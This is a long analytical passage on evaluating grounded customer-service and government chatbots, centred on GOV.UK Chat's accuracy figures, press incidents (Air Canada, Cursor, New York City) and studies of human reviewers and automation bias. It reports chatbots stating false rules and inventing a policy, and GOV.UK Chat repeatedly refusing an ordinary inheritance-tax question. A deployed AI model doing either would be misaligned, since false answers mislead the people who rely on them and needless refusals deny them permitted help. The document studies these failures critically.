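The Government Digital Service, the agency that runs GOV.UK, made its first prototype in July 2023. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for judging each version:

- groundedness: the answer keeps strictly to the GOV.UK content that the software retrieved
- relevance and answer rate: the answer addresses the question, and the system handles out-of-scope questions properly
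- factual accuracy: every fact agrees with a GOV.UK source
- factual completeness: the answer includes all the necessary details
- reliability: performance and answers are consistent
- reputational safety: the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content is low

Each change was meant to improve at least one of these without harming the others. Listing completeness separately is a good decision because answer C would fail on completeness but still do well on groundedness.

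The approved source is a filtered copy of the website. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, and software removes types of document that are likely to contain personal data or don't suit a chatbot. About 100,000 pages remained in October 2025, according to the tool's public record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Whenever staff publish or update a page, the publishing system sends the new version to the search index. A ranking step then favours more current and authoritative types of document. These measures should prevent many errors like answer E, but they can't help when a department hasn't updated its own page.

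The filter also leaves out material that some questions need. *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026), from the British accountants' body ICAEW, notes that the chatbot uses the general guidance of HMRC, the tax authority, but not its more detailed manuals. When only a manual answers a tax question, the chatbot should say that its source doesn't cover the question, as with the one about the shop's return postage.

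The system first searches each new question for patterns such as phone numbers and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds any. A language model then classifies the question and chooses a way to respond, while a guardrail blocks inappropriate requests. If the model drafts an answer, another language model checks the draft for advice, language, tone and quality. The user sees the answer only if it passes.

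No person reviews an answer before the user sees it. The "Human review" section of the DSIT record mentions only the user, whom the app encourages to check the linked pages. The record covers the 2025 test version, but in the agency's May 2026 account, people still review answers only after users receive them. Automatic monitoring flags possible safety and quality problems in live conversations for staff to look at later. Experts also read conversation logs to find recurring faults.

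Reviewing a flagged answer afterwards can improve the system but may come too late to help the person who asked. *Government launches AI chatbot*, an article by the British consumer organisation Which?, reports that the government stores conversations separately from users' login identities. This is good for privacy but probably makes it hard to send a user a correction.

The published descriptions also do not make clear whether a grounding check runs on live answers. The DSIT record lists groundedness among the measures that LLM judges calculate during testing. Its description of the live check mentions quality, which might include groundedness, but does not mention comparing the answer with the retrieved passages. If the live check mainly assesses tone and whether the answer gives advice, a false statement in neutral official language could pass.

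The chatbot also can't yet pass users to a person, though the agency is working on transfers to departments' support staff. When GOV.UK has no complete answer, the chatbot can give a partial one or decline. It can also ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question.

### What "90% accurate" measures

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots that the agency ran. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the app. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and the accuracy score rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest.

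The share of inaccurate answers fell by more than half, from 24% to 10%. The agency credits its data scientists and better language models, but doesn't separate their effects. It also doesn't say whether the two benchmarks used the same questions, so part of the improvement could come from a change in the test.

Assessors labelled an answer "accurate" only if it met all the standards for published government content. The agency says that inaccurate answers had often dealt with only part of a question. Answer C would probably count as inaccurate under this rule. The 10% is therefore a mixture of incomplete and false answers, and nobody outside the agency knows the proportions. The proportions matter because omitting a minor detail from one answer in ten is much less serious than giving one person in ten a false tax rule.

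Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers together. The agency doesn't say how many answers each assessed or how often they agreed, which matters because automated judges vary so much in strictness. Staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand in the first pilot and reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions in the second. If the 90% comes from all 1,338, sampling error is under two percentage points either way, and a lenient judge could easily distort the score by more than that.

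The chatbot answers 88% of in-scope questions. If its 90% accuracy score covers only the questions it answered, then of every 100 in-scope questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none.

Some of the other published figures are weaker. The agency reports that 73% of app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages appear to represent 33 and 29 of the 45 survey responses analysed in the app study. With so few responses, the true share who found it useful could be from about 59% to 84%. The agency also claims that the chatbot's accuracy is in line with industry benchmarks and higher than that of popular consumer assistants on government questions, but it gives no scores for the other systems.

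The agency made the chatbot available in the app on 26 March 2026 without announcing it. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that the chatbot performed at the same level as in the recent pilot, but gives no figure. If the chatbot answered 10,000 of those questions and 90% of the answers were accurate, about 1,000 were inaccurate.

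The chatbot received 15,000 questions in seven weeks, or about 300 a day. If staff had spent five minutes checking each answer before it was sent, the work would have taken about 25 hours a day, enough for three or four people. Users would have waited much longer than 10.7 seconds, and the work would have grown with the number of users. Having staff check only the drafts on risky subjects, such as whether somebody owes tax, would be more practical.

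### The tax-free childcare answer

DSIT's launch-day press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, promised "clear, reliable answers instantly". But the official guidance page, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), calls the tool experimental and tells users to double-check its answers.

Dan Neidle, founder of the think tank Tax Policy Associates, asked the chatbot a series of tax questions, and *The Times* published the results. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* repeats two of them. In one, Neidle asked whether a pay rise from £99,000 to £100,000 would affect his eligibility for tax-free childcare. The chatbot replied that he would remain eligible because "the scheme does not have an upper income limit".

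The scheme does have an income limit. According to the official page *Tax-Free Childcare*, parents cannot claim if either of them expects an adjusted net income "over £100,000" for the tax year. Adjusted net income is roughly taxable income minus items such as pension contributions and gifts to charity. A second government page, Best Start in Life's *Eligibility for Tax-Free Childcare*, gives the same limit and was last updated on 9 April 2026, a month before the launch, so this was not a new rule that the chatbot had yet to receive.

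The chatbot's conclusion may still have been right. A £1,000 rise on a £99,000 salary makes exactly £100,000, which isn't over the limit, so somebody with no other income, whose partner also met the conditions, would have kept the childcare support. But £50 of savings interest would have taken the same person over the limit, and anyone who believed the chatbot's reason might have accepted a larger rise without checking how it affected their support.

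The answer omitted the limit and also denied that there was one, so it contradicted the approved source, as the 60 days in answer B did. Its conclusion happened to be correct for the simplest case.

A good grounding check should have flagged the statement that no limit exists, because the retrieved passages either included the limit and contradicted the statement, or covered only the other conditions and didn't entail it. A check that looks only for contradictions could have missed the statement if the passages left out the limit. The passages aren't public, so there is no way to tell whether they included the limit, or whether the search or the model was at fault.

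The chatbot's exact wording is uncertain. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, an opinion piece by a consultancy, describes the chatbot as saying that no upper limit affected the person "at that level". That version would be close to true, and its main fault would be leaving out the £100,000 figure. LBC's account is better evidence because it puts the blunter wording in quotation marks, but both accounts draw on *The Times*.

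Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government and data, defended the chatbot in *The Times*, describing the testing as exhaustive and the answers as "much more accurate than the human context". The government also stressed that the chatbot provides information and not guidance. LBC reports no reply about the childcare answer itself. The distinction between information and guidance doesn't justify that answer, because whether a scheme has an income limit is information.

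Murray's comparison with people would need figures for call-centre staff answering the same questions under the same standard. The consultancy's article makes a further objection that seems right. A person at a helpline can ask about other income, look up a case or transfer the call, so comparing one reply with another leaves out much of what the helpline does. (People at helplines also make mistakes, and callers wait on hold.)

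### Outside tests since the launch

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked the GOV.UK chatbot a range of common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) praises one answer, on whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. The chatbot gave the correct £10,000 threshold, mentioned that other circumstances might require a return, and explained how the tax authority collects tax from people who don't file one. Other answers in this test, and in those by Neidle and Which?, had various faults.

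| Subject of the question | The chatbot's answer | What was wrong | Would a perfect grounding check flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling two MacBooks for £1,300 (Neidle) | It depends whether capital gains tax applies to the profit | The tax doesn't apply to a MacBook, according to Neidle | Probably not, if it has a page with the general rule |
| Giving a house to a sister (LITRG) | No capital gains tax arises | Tax may be due, because a gift generally counts as a disposal at market value | Yes, unless a retrieved passage was itself wrong |
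| Repaying a winter fuel payment with a £33,000 pension (LITRG) | No | The £35,000 threshold applies to total income, which the chatbot didn't know | Yes, for the unqualified "No" |
| Tax on rent (Which?) | The £1,000 allowance, the reporting limits and a deadline | Missing details, including the choice between the allowance and actual expenses | No |

The answer about the house would be broadly right for a gift to a husband or wife, so the model may have applied the rule for spouses to a different relative. LITRG acknowledges that the winter fuel answer later includes advice to check the income threshold. But somebody who stops reading after "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment" won't see that advice.

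The answer about rent also left out new digital reporting rules for landlords with incomes above £50,000. When the Which? writer asked about those rules directly, the chatbot explained them in detail, with thresholds and dates. The information was therefore in the approved source and the system could find it, but the chatbot didn't include it in its answer to the broader question, where a new landlord would most need it.

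The chatbot's guardrails let through a false statement about childcare, but they also blocked a fairly ordinary question. The Which? writer asked several times how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate, and the chatbot refused each time. On the third attempt, it said the response hadn't met the content guidelines. The rule against giving advice probably caused the refusals, since GOV.UK publishes general rules on gifts and exemptions that could have formed an answer.

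LITRG suspects that accuracy on tax is below 90%, but it gives no percentage and describes its sample as much smaller than the government's. The testers also chose their questions, and articles tend to include the most interesting failures. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (July 2026) repeats LITRG's findings, so it shouldn't count as a second test. These tests show that particular errors survived the pilots, but the samples are too small to overturn the government's average. Accuracy on tax, one of the subjects users ask about most, may well be below that average.

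*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group, examines software that the Home Office uses to summarise asylum cases. The group found higher error rates in spot checks of live summaries than in the pilot. Experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries made between April and July. Summarising an interview differs from answering a tax question, and the group opposes how the government uses these tools, but the result is a reason to want figures from live use rather than assume that a pilot's error rate will continue after launch.

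### LinkedIn's simulation

The results in LinkedIn's paper on its customer-support system, whose document snapshots were described at the beginning, look much better. In a simulation, under 0.1% of the full system's answers contained unsupported claims, compared with between 4.8% and 6.2% for simpler designs. An LLM judge graded the answers.

The judge's own errors set a limit on how literally anyone can read such a low figure. If e is the true share of answers with unsupported claims, the share that the judge reports is

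reported share = e × recall + (1 − e) × false positive rate

If a system made no errors, the share of its answers reported as having problems would equal the judge's false positive rate. A judge with GPT-4o-mini's false positive rate in Sinha's test would flag about 7% of a perfect system's answers. LinkedIn's reported share was below 0.1%, so its judge must have flagged hardly any good answers.

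That could mean the judge was very accurate on this material, or that it missed many unsupported claims. If it had no false alarms but caught only half of the unsupported claims, the true rate could be nearly 0.2%, and if it caught only a tenth, nearly 1%. Having people label a few hundred of the answers, including some with planted errors, would help show which is true.

The comparison between designs is more convincing than the absolute rate, because a lenient judge would have lowered every design's rate. The full system's reported rate was at least 48 times lower than the best simpler design's, and ordinary leniency is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The comparison could still be misleading if the developers had tuned the full system to satisfy the same judge.

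Simulated customers may also ask clearer questions than real ones. The measure also leaves out expired help articles and missing conditions.

### Ratings near the top of the scale

Human ratings of a live system can be hard to interpret in another way. In a study of a RAG system in production, people rated groundedness at 4.78 out of 5 on average, yet the measured agreement between raters was close to zero. This doesn't necessarily mean they were guessing, because they could have given almost identical scores.

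Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when nearly everyone uses the top of the scale. Imagine two raters who each give 78% of answers a 5 and the other 22% a 4. Both average exactly 4.78. If their choices had nothing to do with each other, they would agree this often:

0.78² + 0.22² = 0.66

Two raters who gave the same score to 66% of the answers, and never differed by more than one point, would therefore have a kappa of about (0.66 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66) = 0. Measures based on correlation have a similar problem. When almost all the answers deserve similar scores, the raters have few real differences to agree about, and most of the variation comes from small differences in how strict each rater is.

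When agreement is near zero, a team can't use the ratings to pick out the bad answers, although the average may still be right. Nor can it use them to set a threshold, for example, or to test whether a grounding check finds the same faults as people do.

Systems with different rates of serious error can have the same average score. The average is 4.78 if 22% of answers get a 4 and the rest a 5, with no serious errors. It is also 4.78 if 5.5% get a 1 and the rest a 5, which means about one customer in eighteen would get a badly wrong answer. A report should therefore give the number of low scores along with the average.

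High scores could also come from raters who give a 5 to anything that reads well. The team could test for this by adding some answers like B to the set. If those also get a 5, the raters are too lenient. If everyone gives them a 1, agreement will rise because the raters will have a clear difference to agree on.

### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could apply for the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of his ticket's issue date. The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out refunds for trips already taken. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards, but the airline refused.

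He took the case to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, Canada. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him, and that he could have found the correct rule by following the link. The tribunal rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. It found that Air Canada had made a negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had lost money by relying on it. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, a little over C$800 in total.

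A grounding check against the bereavement page would very likely have caught the error, because the reply contradicted the page on the point that mattered. The right page should have been easy to find, since the reply linked to it.

The Air Canada case often appears in lists of AI hallucinations, but the tribunal's decision doesn't establish that a language model was involved, so there may have been no generated draft to check. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the conversation took place at about the time OpenAI first released ChatGPT. A person may have written the reply in advance. If so, the error was closer to a contradiction between two documents, and the airline could have found it by comparing its stored replies with its current policies.

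### Cursor's invented policy

Cursor sells an AI programming tool. In April 2025, some of its customers found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them wrote to the company's support, an AI agent that signed as "Sam" replied that this was expected behaviour because a subscription covered only one device.

The company had no such policy. Customers discussed the reply online, and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised and said people could use the product on several machines. He thought a change meant to improve security might have caused the logouts. The company said it would label AI replies to support emails.

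This looks like the easiest of the cases for a grounding check to catch. Unless some document mentioned a limit of one device, a check that requires support for every claim would have flagged this one, but a check that looks only for contradictions might have passed it. Cursor hasn't published what the agent could read or whether any check ran on its replies.

Flagging the reply wouldn't have solved the customer's problem, though. The logouts apparently came from a new fault that no help article described, so another draft from the same documents could only have been another guess. Escalating to a person was the right response, and reports of the same new fault from several customers would have been useful to the engineers.

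### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners with the city's rules. In March 2024 The Markup, an American news organisation, reported that the chatbot was telling them that illegal practices were allowed. It said employers could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash.

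Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and defended it as a new technology that the city would improve. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that he would shut it down as part of his plans to save money.

The text the chatbot retrieved isn't public, so it isn't clear whether a grounding check would have caught these answers. If it retrieved the relevant rules, the answers contradicted them. If it retrieved only general pages on running a shop, nothing in them supported "you can refuse cash", and a strict check would have stopped that answer. The check would have missed the errors if the city's pages were out of date or gave a general rule without the local exception. For example, the law on cash is only a few years old, and an older page on accepting payments might not have mentioned it.

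Ordinary test questions would probably have found these faults before launch. Tips, vouchers and cash are common subjects for small businesses, and the city employs people who know the answers. Testers could have included "the answer does not allow an employer to keep tips" in a list of assertions like Breeden's without knowing in advance how the model might go wrong.

### Who bears the cost

Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake, but a British taxpayer who relies on a wrong answer from GOV.UK Chat will probably bear the cost. Which? explains that the taxpayer still owes the correct tax and may also face a penalty. Incorrect advice can bind HMRC only if it was reasonable to rely on it and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. HMRC considers whether the advice was clear and unconditional, whether it directly influenced what the person did, and whether the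 person would end up worse off. Which? thinks a claim based on the chatbot's advice would be unlikely to succeed because the app repeatedly tells users to check the linked guidance.

Moffatt's chatbot also linked to the correct page, and the tribunal didn't hold the link against him. But a company can refund the difference between two fares, whereas a tax authority usually has to collect what the law requires, whatever somebody told the taxpayer. The tribunal's decision also doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada. An organisation shouldn't assume that a link and a warning will protect it everywhere.

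Legal liability also affects the cost calculation behind a threshold. If customers bear the loss, the operator saves little by preventing an error and may set its threshold too leniently. A public service should count the £2,000 that a parent loses through a wrong childcare answer, even if no court would make the government pay it.

### What published results and incidents can establish

Operators choose which results to publish and usually define success themselves. GOV.UK Chat's 90% counts only answers that meet every standard of published content, LinkedIn's 0.1% measures unsupported claims in a simulation, and the 4.78 is an average of subjective ratings. These figures can't be meaningfully compared. GOV.UK Chat could easily be the most reliable of the three, because its measure also penalises missing details.

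Self-reported results are most useful for comparing versions of one system under the same test, as with LinkedIn's designs. They are weaker evidence about faults the operator cannot notice. For example, the Government Digital Service reports that its guardrails stopped all 508 attempts in the pilots to trick GOV.UK Chat into a harmful response, but that total can include only recognised attempts.

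Incidents have a different selection problem. Before an error becomes a news story, somebody has to notice it, care about it and find an audience:

publicised errors = answers × error rate × share of errors that somebody publicises

If a service has given a million answers and ten of its errors have become news stories, its error rate could be 1%, with one error in a thousand becoming public, or 0.1%, with one in a hundred. The share of errors that become public is unknown, and it surely differs between an airline, a software company with vocal customers and a tax authority.

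Users notice some kinds of error more easily than others. Cursor's customers knew at once that something was wrong, because they had been using several devices. A parent who is never told about an income limit may not notice the omission until a demand for repayment arrives, and even then may not connect it with the chatbot. Public incidents therefore probably overrepresent invented policies relative to omissions and expired rules.

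A single well-documented case can still settle some questions. Moffatt's case shows that a company can be liable for a chatbot's statement even when the correct rule is one click away. The childcare answer shows that a system restricted to official guidance, with a check on every draft, can still contradict that guidance. Neither case shows how often this happens. An estimate for the industry would need random samples of live answers from many operators, with outside experts judging them by the same definition. No such collection appears to exist.

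## What human reviewers catch and miss

Escalation helps only if the reviewer notices what is wrong with a doubtful answer. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed systems and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. In the cost rule for escalation, h is the share of errors that reviewers catch. The shop's examples have so far set it at 50% or 100%, but in experiments it has ranged from under 20% to over 90%, depending on the task, the reviewers and what they saw beside the answer.

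### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output against the evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a reviewer approves answer B with its 60 days. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, a reviewer might correct a highlighted claim about postage and miss a wrong return period in the sentence before it.

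Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested something close to the shop's situation. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw a RAG system's answer with its sources and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The system helped them correct 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

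The physicians also judged whether the sources supported the system's answer. In 48 cases the physician had been right and the system was wrong. When no source seemed to support the wrong answer, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The citations weren't randomly assigned, so the wrong answers with plausible sources may have come from harder questions, and physicians already inclined to switch may have judged the sources more leniently. The pattern is still worrying for answer E, because its source would support every word.

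A study of radiologists found a much larger effect, though it may not carry over to text. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Rating a mammogram leaves more room for doubt than comparing "60 days" with a one-line policy, so wrong figures should mislead the shop's reviewers less often.

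Other studies found much less harm, but some of their percentages are misleadingly low because they include cases where the AI was right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which readers lost accuracy after seeing the AI's output in only 0.6% of 5,264 observations. But the AI was wrong in just 120 of the 5,264. Twelve observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, about one in ten of the cases where that could happen. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), also on pathology, found that wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, but the 560 include cases where the advice was right. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it did seem to make the resulting errors larger. To estimate h, the shop needs the share of wrong drafts in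 which reviewers catch the error.

People can also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. At the shop, a reviewer who did the same would spend time rewriting good drafts.

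Trained staff may be less prone to automation bias than other reviewers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine earlier studies that found the bias and four that didn't. The evidence for the bias was weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and several of the studies that found it had used online workers with no stake in the result. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were also experts, but they were answering quiz questions and no patient depended on their answers.

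### Evidence beside the answer

When reviewers are given evidence to help them check answers, its form matters a great deal. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. The team had a model write plausible wrong answers, which made up about 30% of the total. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the last saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

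The published averages also reveal how many errors each group caught, since 30% of the answers were wrong:

errors caught = ½ × (1 + (share judged correctly − share accepted) / 0.30)

| What people saw | Seconds per judgement | Judged correctly | Accepted | Errors caught (calculated) | Good answers rejected (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
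| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

Readers of the explanations let through about three times as many errors as readers of the paragraphs, although the groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. A team that looked only at accuracy would probably choose the explanations, because they were quickest. The shop's cut-off for review is about 6% if h is 0.81 and about 12% if h is 0.40, before allowing for good drafts that reviewers reject.

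The test put explanations at a disadvantage because the team's prompt told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones. A grounding check that explains why it flagged a claim gives reviewers reasons to doubt the answer. Its explanations might make them reject good answers rather than accept bad ones, but Irons and colleagues didn't test that.

Highlighting can have a similar effect. *HoT* (2025) has a model mark the key facts in a question and the places where its answer uses them. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers to mathematics and reading questions, with a two-minute limit for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. The highlights cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds and raised the share of correct answers that students accepted from 78.8% to 84.5%. But the share of wrong answers that students caught fell from 72.2% to 54.8%.

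*HoT* argues that highlights would still help in practice, because models are right more often than wrong. In a queue of 1,000 drafts with 50 errors, these rates would improve average accuracy, raising correct judgements from about 785 to 830. But reviewers would also miss 23 errors instead of 14, and at €80 each, the nine extra errors would probably cost the shop more than the time saved was worth. The highlights in this test marked what the answer relied on. The result may not apply to a detector such as LettuceDetect, which marks suspect words and so directs reviewers to likely errors.

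Links to sources made people less likely to accept a model's wrong answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). In the experiment, 308 people answered eight hard factual questions with help from a model that was wrong half the time. They agreed with its wrong answers 78.2% of the time when it gave only an answer. Adding an explanation raised this to 82.8%, and adding sources lowered it to 68.2%. With both, the figure was 76.9%, so the explanation undid most of the benefit. However, 189 people never clicked on a source. When the model was wrong, people who clicked reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when people had sources and ignored them, though people who click are probably more careful anyway. It would be safer to show reviewers the passage itself than to rely on them to click a link.

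Reviewers who trust a model less may not edit its answers more. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that splits a model's answer into claims and shows each beside the matching evidence. Twenty-six NASA researchers edited model-written drafts using both this interface and an ordinary one with source links. Their trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but their final texts stayed about as close to the drafts as before. The study measured how much they edited, not whether they fixed the right things, so the quality of their edits may still have improved.

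### Rare errors and long shifts

Breeden calls reliance on human monitors "one of the great fallacies" in discussions of how to oversee generative AI. In *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, he cites two effects besides automation bias. People detect fewer problems the longer they monitor something, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. They also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. A reviewer who has just approved 200 good drafts is therefore more likely to miss the next bad one.

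His evidence for the vigilance decrement comes from air traffic control, industrial inspection and military surveillance, and his evidence for the prevalence effect comes from airport screeners and inspectors of nuclear weapons parts. He reports the direction of these effects but not detection rates, so h can't be estimated from his paper. Watching bags go past is also a different job from approving or rejecting each draft. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* raises the same concern in banking. It quotes Patrick Hall of George Washington University, who says of people who check a system every day and find nothing wrong that "your brain will tune out".

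The experiments with language-model answers don't establish how large the effect is, because errors were common and the sessions were short. Irons and colleagues' participants took 17 minutes on average, and nearly a third of what they saw was wrong. A reviewer who reads drafts all week, with an error in one of every hundred, would probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

Breeden's remedy is to have a language model select what people read. At the shop, the imaginary check would raise the error rate in what reviewers read from 5% to 31%, about the same as in Irons and colleagues' experiment. This would help, but reviewers would never see the 70 ungrounded answers a month that the check misses. If they catch 81% of the errors in the queue, the check and the reviewers together catch 0.86 × 0.81, or about 70%, of all ungrounded answers. To do as well, reviewers reading all 10,000 answers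 would have to catch 70% of the errors at the lower error rate, and their work would cost seven times as much, so selection is the better choice for most topics.

This approach misses errors like E, which a grounding check never selects for review, and the list of assertions can itself contain mistakes. Someone therefore needs to read a random sample of the messages that pass.

### Before, during or after the conversation

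A person can check a draft answer before the customer sees it, take over the conversation, or read the answer afterwards. Few published studies compare the three, but their drawbacks are easy to describe.

| | Review before release | Live handover | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay for the customer | Until someone reads the draft | Until someone is free to talk | None |
| Cost | One review for each draft held back | Highest, since staff must be available when customers write | Lowest, since staff can work in batches and read a sample |
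| Harm prevented | All harm from the errors that reviewers catch | The same, and staff can ask for missing facts | Only what a late correction can still undo |

Review before release suits an answer that the documents can settle, such as B. Handover suits the customer who hasn't said whether she opened her headphones, because a person can ask her. It also suits a question that the documents don't answer. Staff replies need checking too. Breeden mentions studies in which call-centre staff gave wrong information at a "surprisingly high rate", though he gives no figure. He also notes that a fallback to human agents works only if trained people are available at short notice.

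Review afterwards adds a term to the cost rule:

p × h × s × cost of an error > cost of a review

Here, s is the share of the harm that a correction can still prevent. If the shop writes to a customer the same afternoon, before she posts her opened headphones, s is close to 1. If half the harm has already happened, s is 0.5, and the cut-off for a perfect reviewer doubles from 5% to 10%. If a service can't contact the person again, as may be true of GOV.UK Chat, s is near zero.

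Late review can still be valuable when many answers share a fault. Suppose an expired passage produces 40 wrong answers a month, each costing the shop €80. The first reviewer to notice and remove the passage saves the shop €3,200 a month, far more than correcting one reply would.

### What a reviewer needs

The reviewer needs the customer's question first, because answer C is wrong only for someone who has opened the box. The reviewer then needs the draft with the disputed claim marked, and the source passage with its date and version. The date matters because a reviewer who sees only the 14-day passage will approve E, just as the grounding check did.

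A single passage may also leave out the sentence that matters, so the screen should link to the whole current policy. In Irons and colleagues' study, the kind of evidence people saw made no clear difference to their accuracy on simple facts. On lists and summaries, people who saw the full article were more accurate than those who saw the explanations, and probably more accurate than those who saw three paragraphs.

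Correcting a draft should take no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when the fix took extra work. If approval takes one click and rejection opens a form with six fields, the shop should expect more approvals.

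The order in which reviewers see things may matter too, since *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. The shop could show reviewers the question and the policy, and reveal the draft only after they have noted their own answer. Wrong advice can still sway people who answer first. Chanda and colleagues' physicians all did so, and they gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the system was wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors and language models, also mentions a trial in which a related technique failed to reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. Answering first takes extra time, which is easiest to justify for dangerous topics such as overheating batteries.

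Finally, the reviewer needs to be able to correct the source. Someone who changes 14 days to 30 in one draft but can't edit the outdated policy behind it will see the same error again. If only the policy's owner may edit it, the reviewer should at least be able to withdraw it from search until the owner has checked it.

### Random checks of released answers

Reviewers who see only flagged answers can't measure how many ungrounded answers the check misses. The shop's reviewers would find up to 430 ungrounded answers a month whether the check had missed 70 others or 700. To estimate the number missed, staff have to read a random sample of the answers that went out.

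A clean sample is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose staff read 300 released answers and find no errors. The highest error rate that would still give a clean sample 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which makes p about 1%. That is the 95% upper bound, and for any clean sample of reasonable size it is close to 3 divided by the number of answers. If the 300 came from the 8,620 answers that the check passed in a month, as many as 86 of those could be ungrounded. Since the check flagged 430, its recall would be at least 430/516, or about 83%.

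This calculation assumes that the auditors notice every error. If they catch only 80%, the bound rises to about 1.25%, and if they catch 40%, it rises to 2.5%. They should therefore work slowly and compare each answer with the current policy, not only with the retrieved passages. They should not know which answers passed the check, and mixing in some flagged answers helps to hide this. The sample should also include answers that a reviewer approved, so that auditors can find errors the reviewers missed.

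Less formal checks are also useful. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes one live agent system whose 4,286 automated tests and 827 governance checks kept passing during most of its silent failures. The best detector was a person who spent half an hour a week using the product as a customer would. This is one team's experience, and such a session can't produce an error rate, but it can reveal faults that nobody had thought to test for.

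### Planted errors

An audit shows how many errors got out, and planted errors help show whether that is partly because reviewers miss them. If reviewers stop 40 of 50 planted drafts, h, the share of faulty drafts they stop, is about 80%, and the true figure is probably between 67% and 89%. At €4 a review, checking 50 planted drafts costs €200.

The planted drafts have to resemble real ones, and the best material is old mistakes with the details changed. Irons and colleagues had a model write plausible wrong answers, then a team member edited them to match the right answers in format and level of detail so that nobody could spot them by their style. The software must also stop a planted draft from reaching a customer if a reviewer approves it.

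The shop should count each kind of error separately. If reviewers stop nine in ten drafts like B but only three in ten like C, the shop should show them the whole policy before it considers hiring more reviewers. Planted copies of E, with the old date visible, test whether reviewers read the dates. The shop should also have a second person check some rejected drafts, since reviewers who reject everything would score 100% on planted errors.

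Planting errors changes the queue being measured. In a queue of 1,000 drafts with 10 real errors, adding 20 planted ones nearly triples the error rate. If Breeden is right about rare errors, the higher rate should keep reviewers more alert, which is a good reason to plant errors. But h is then measured with planted errors in the queue, and it may fall if the shop stops planting them.

### What the law requires

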